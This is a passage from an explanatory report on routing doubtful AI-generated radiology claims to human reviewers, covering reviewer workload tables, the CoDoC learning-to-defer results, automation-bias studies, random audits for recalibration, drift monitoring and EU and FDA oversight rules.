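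Deferred claims should go to someone with the experience to overrule the draft. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two or three senior readers with at least five years of experience reviewed mammograms that the AI would have recalled but the ordinary readers had not. The senior readers could see the regions the AI had marked. A claim verifier could provide similar evidence if it also predicts a location, as the chest X-ray checker from Mahmood and colleagues does.

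The system also needs a default for when nobody is available to review a flagged claim. Mahmood and colleagues note that automated preliminary reports are valuable in emergency rooms where a radiologist may not be immediately available, but deferral may not work there for the same reason. Deleting the claim is a poor default, because if the report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, a doctor may assume it has been ruled out. The system could instead list the finding as "not assessed", label the whole report as unreviewed and alert the on-call doctor if the finding would be urgent.

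### How much work the reviewers get

Suppose a hospital's system produces 2,000 claims a day, of which 10% are false. A verifier that flags 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones sends 160 false and 360 true claims to review, or 520 in total. It releases the other 1,480, 40 of which are false.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this verifier has an AUROC of about 0.88. The table shows how many claims weaker verifiers would have to flag to catch the same 160 errors. It assumes each review takes one minute.

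| AUROC | True claims flagged | Claims to review | Hours of review | False claims among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 20% | 520 | 8.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.82 | 33% | 746 | 12.4 | 3.2% |
| 0.63 | 65% | 1,321 | 22.0 | 5.9% |
| 0.52 | 78% | 1,563 | 26.1 | 9.2% |

CLIP achieved an AUROC of about 0.52 on newer generators' claims about photographs. At that AUROC, the reviewers do three times as much work as with the best verifier in the table, and the released claims are barely more accurate than unfiltered ones.

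A hospital may have to set the threshold by how many claims its staff can review. If they can check only 200 claims a day, the best verifier in the table would send them about 105 of the 200 false claims. The worst would send them about 22, compared with 20 for random selection.

Some false claims do more harm than others. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers added mistakes to reports, intending each one to be clinically significant, but the four radiologists who marked the errors judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. The system can therefore rank the queue by the probability that a claim is false multiplied by the harm it would do. If wrongly ruling out a pneumothorax has a harm score of 50 and inventing an insignificant finding has a score of 1, a 20% chance of the first error gets a priority of 10 and a 60% chance of the second gets 0.6.

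Serious errors may also be rare. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three senior radiologists found no critical errors in 96.9% of AI-generated reports and 98.8% of the original reports. If a verifier flagged 80% of the AI-generated reports with a critical error and 20% of those without, only about one in nine flagged reports would contain a critical error.

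People can also miss errors when they check claims quickly. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds to find the wrong word, if there was one, in a short image description. They sorted the false descriptions by how many of five people found the error. Of those they kept, 351 were easy, usually because they named an invented object or made another obvious mistake. The other 219 were hard and mostly had subtle errors in attributes, materials or local relations. Only 20% of the participants noticed the error in a claim that a boat was made of wood. Similarity scores also handle materials and relations poorly, so a quick human check may miss many of the same errors as the encoder. Experts with more time would presumably do better.

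### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold defers cases based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong. But an image that is hard for the AI may also be hard for the radiologist, and then deferring helps little. Learning to defer means training a model to choose between the AI and a person according to which is more likely to be right. The training data must include the AI's output, the correct answer and a person's answer for each case.

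Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Their system, CoDoC, uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score *z*, so it works with commercial products that a hospital can't modify.

If the AI calls a mammogram positive, deferring changes the result only if the clinician would call it negative. This prevents a false alarm if the patient is healthy but misses a cancer if she is ill. Let *λ* be the weight on sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and 1 − *λ* the weight on specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). The system should defer if

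$$(1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{clinician negative} \mid \text{healthy}) > \lambda\, f(z, \text{clinician negative} \mid \text{ill})$$

where *f* is how common that combination of score and clinician's opinion is in each group. If the AI calls the mammogram negative, the system should defer if

$$\lambda\, f(z, \text{clinician positive} \mid \text{ill}) > (1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{clinician positive} \mid \text{healthy})$$

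The data used to fit the rule for UK mammograms included only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. With so few cancers, many thresholds can fit equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing them, which makes the rule less dependent on individual cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The results below are for a version that deferred to this double reading.

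| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading alone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

CoDoC reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. The paper also reports 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 21% fewer. The setting that found more cancers would detect about 14 more of the 414 in the test set but cause about 250 more false alarms. The researchers still counted its specificity as no worse than double reading's, because their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points.

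For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have improved the results significantly. A claim verifier has the same limitation if its score barely distinguishes false claims from true ones.

The CoDoC results come from past decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions if an AI had handed them the cases.

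Some prospective evidence now supports dividing work between AI and radiologists. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists read only about a third of mammograms because the AI excluded the low-risk ones. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by almost as much. However, Roy, Sossavi and Molière's *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* warns that replacing the second reader with AI may simply move the work to the people who settle disagreements.

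*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a similar approach on 324 chest X-rays, each read by up to ten radiologists. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that chose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than these. A version that could also defer to a radiologist with AI help reached 97.5% accuracy and deferred 38.2% of cases.

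The system matched that result when its only input was the name of the finding, so its choice for each finding could have been written in a simple table. A claim verifier could start with a similar table that sends claims about counts to an object detector and a suspected pneumothorax to a radiologist. The evidence is limited because Sun and colleagues had to combine the radiologists' answers into one average reader. They repeated the test on two larger datasets, but there they simulated the AI and the help it gave to radiologists.

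### What deferral does to people's decisions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians decide as usual when an AI hands them a case. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), any combination or none. The clinicians first worked without AI. In later cases, some saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

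| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by only 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age and profession, so experience with AI may not explain the gap.

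These results suggest that a verifier should replace a doubtful claim such as "There is a pneumothorax" with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" and require the radiologist to answer it before signing the report. Just removing the claim and adding a note that the verifier has deferred would be less safe.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. A verifier can cause it through the claims it does not flag. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test in which an AI missed the cancer in 14 mammograms. Radiologists working without the AI found 71% of these cancers, compared with 39% for those who used it, and eye tracking suggested that the AI users searched the images less thoroughly. If a screen highlights doubtful claims, reviewers may likewise pay less attention to the others, including the 40 errors in the example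 above.

Reliance on AI can also grow over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. This could mean that they had learned when to trust the tool or that they were checking it less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change.

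In an experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists depended more on the AI under time pressure. A verifier that flags too many true claims could put reviewers under the same pressure.

Too many false alarms can also cause alert fatigue, where people start dismissing warnings without checking them. In the example with 520 flags, 69% are false alarms. None of these experiments tested how people respond to months of mostly unnecessary flags, so a hospital would have to measure this itself. It could plant known errors, as *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) did when it added one to three errors to half of its simulated AI drafts. Before releasing a report in live use, the system would have to remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

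### Whether to show the draft, the score or the region

Hiding the draft until the radiologist has looked at the image is meant to reduce automation bias, but it made little difference in one small study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's recommendations changed by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it after their own reading. Hiding the draft still makes it possible to record an independent first reading, which shows when the AI has changed someone's mind.

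Evidence on showing people a verifier's score is indirect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the AI risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. A similarity score such as 0.193 would mean little to a radiologist, so a system that shows a score should show a calibrated probability. It should do so only if that probability varies enough between claims to be useful.

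Highlighting the relevant region looks more promising, but the results are inconsistent. In the study of six radiologists, they followed wrong advice less often, about 17% to 18% of the time, when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the AI. This held whether the advice came before or after their first reading. But the radiologists apparently always did the heatmap session last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

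An earlier study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, found much less benefit. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with biased AI predictions and 63.9% when the AI also gave explanations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

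Highlighting also can't prevent a wrong AI decision from making people less accurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw both a heatmap and the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

A cautious design would have the radiologist look at the whole image and record their findings first. It would then show the flagged claims as questions, marking the relevant region of the image if the checker can provide one. The hospital should test this against its current process, because the studies don't show that any of these displays works reliably.

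### Why reviewed claims are not enough for recalibration

Using reviewers' labels to update the calibration curve can bias it, because flagged claims are not a random sample. In the example, 160 of the 520 flagged claims are false, or 31%, although only 10% of all claims are. If the builder used 31% as the new base rate, every claim's odds of being true would fall to a quarter of what they were. A claim with a probability of 95% would drop to 83%. More claims would then fall below the release threshold, and reviewers would get more work although the generator's accuracy hadn't changed.

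Fitting a new curve to the scores of flagged claims would avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't show how accurate the claims above the threshold are. Suppose a new generator makes 80 more false claims a day, and all of them score high enough for release. Reviewers still get 520 claims, including 160 false ones, while released errors rise from 40 to 120.

The system therefore needs random audits of released claims. If it releases *N* claims and people label a random *m* of them, each error in the audit stands for *N*/*m* errors among the released claims. With *F* false claims among those flagged, *k* errors in the audit and *T* claims in total, the estimated share of false claims is

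$$\frac{F + (N/m)\,k}{T}$$

If people audit 148 of the 1,480 released claims and find four errors, the estimated error rate is (160 + 10 × 4)/2,000, or 10%. When the builder fits a new curve, each audited claim should likewise count ten times as much as a flagged one. An audit this small gives an imprecise estimate, and certifying a low error rate requires the larger samples given earlier for the Clopper-Pearson limit.

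The auditors shouldn't see the verifier's score or know whether it released the claim. For some cases, a radiologist should also read the image without seeing the draft, which is the only way to find omissions. If reviewers who saw the draft label the flagged claims, the hospital should have someone else label a sample independently. Otherwise, automation bias could enter the calibration data.

### When to recalibrate

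Several kinds of change can make an old threshold unsafe:

- A new generator may make subtler errors, which the verifier is less likely to catch.
- A new camera, X-ray machine or image-processing program may change the contrast or framing, which can shift every similarity score.
- A new prompt may produce longer reports, and later claims tend to contain more errors.
- A new population changes which findings are common. A threshold set on outpatients may not suit intensive care, where many X-rays show tubes and lines.
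- A new encoder, text template or way of splitting claims changes the score itself.

Some of these changes happen without the hospital's involvement, for example when a supplier updates its software. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in performance after such an update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

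Between tests, the hospital can watch for changes in the scores and in the share of claims flagged, without needing labels. If the verifier normally flags 26% of 2,000 daily claims, the rate should vary by about one percentage point from day to day, or somewhat more because claims come in groups. A jump to 35% would be worth investigating. A steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, as the example with 80 extra errors shows, so the audits have to continue.

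After a planned change, the hospital should send every claim to a person until it has tested the new version on fresh labelled cases. It can then adjust or refit the calibration curve, as described earlier, and reset the threshold if necessary. But if the AUROC has fallen to near 0.5, the hospital will have to keep sending most claims to review or use a different verifier.

### What the law requires

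Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to check every output, and the measures depend on the risk, the context and how independently the system operates. Putting a radiologist at the end of the process may not be enough if they have hundreds of flags to check and no time to look at the images.

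A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, so it covers most radiology software. An ordinary photo-captioning app would usually not count as high-risk.

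*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that regulators and professional bodies expect developers of medical AI to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral behaviour for each case. The US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out future changes to an AI device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A company that expects to adjust its verifier's threshold could include the recalibration procedure in such a plan, along with the test data and the maximum error rate allowed.
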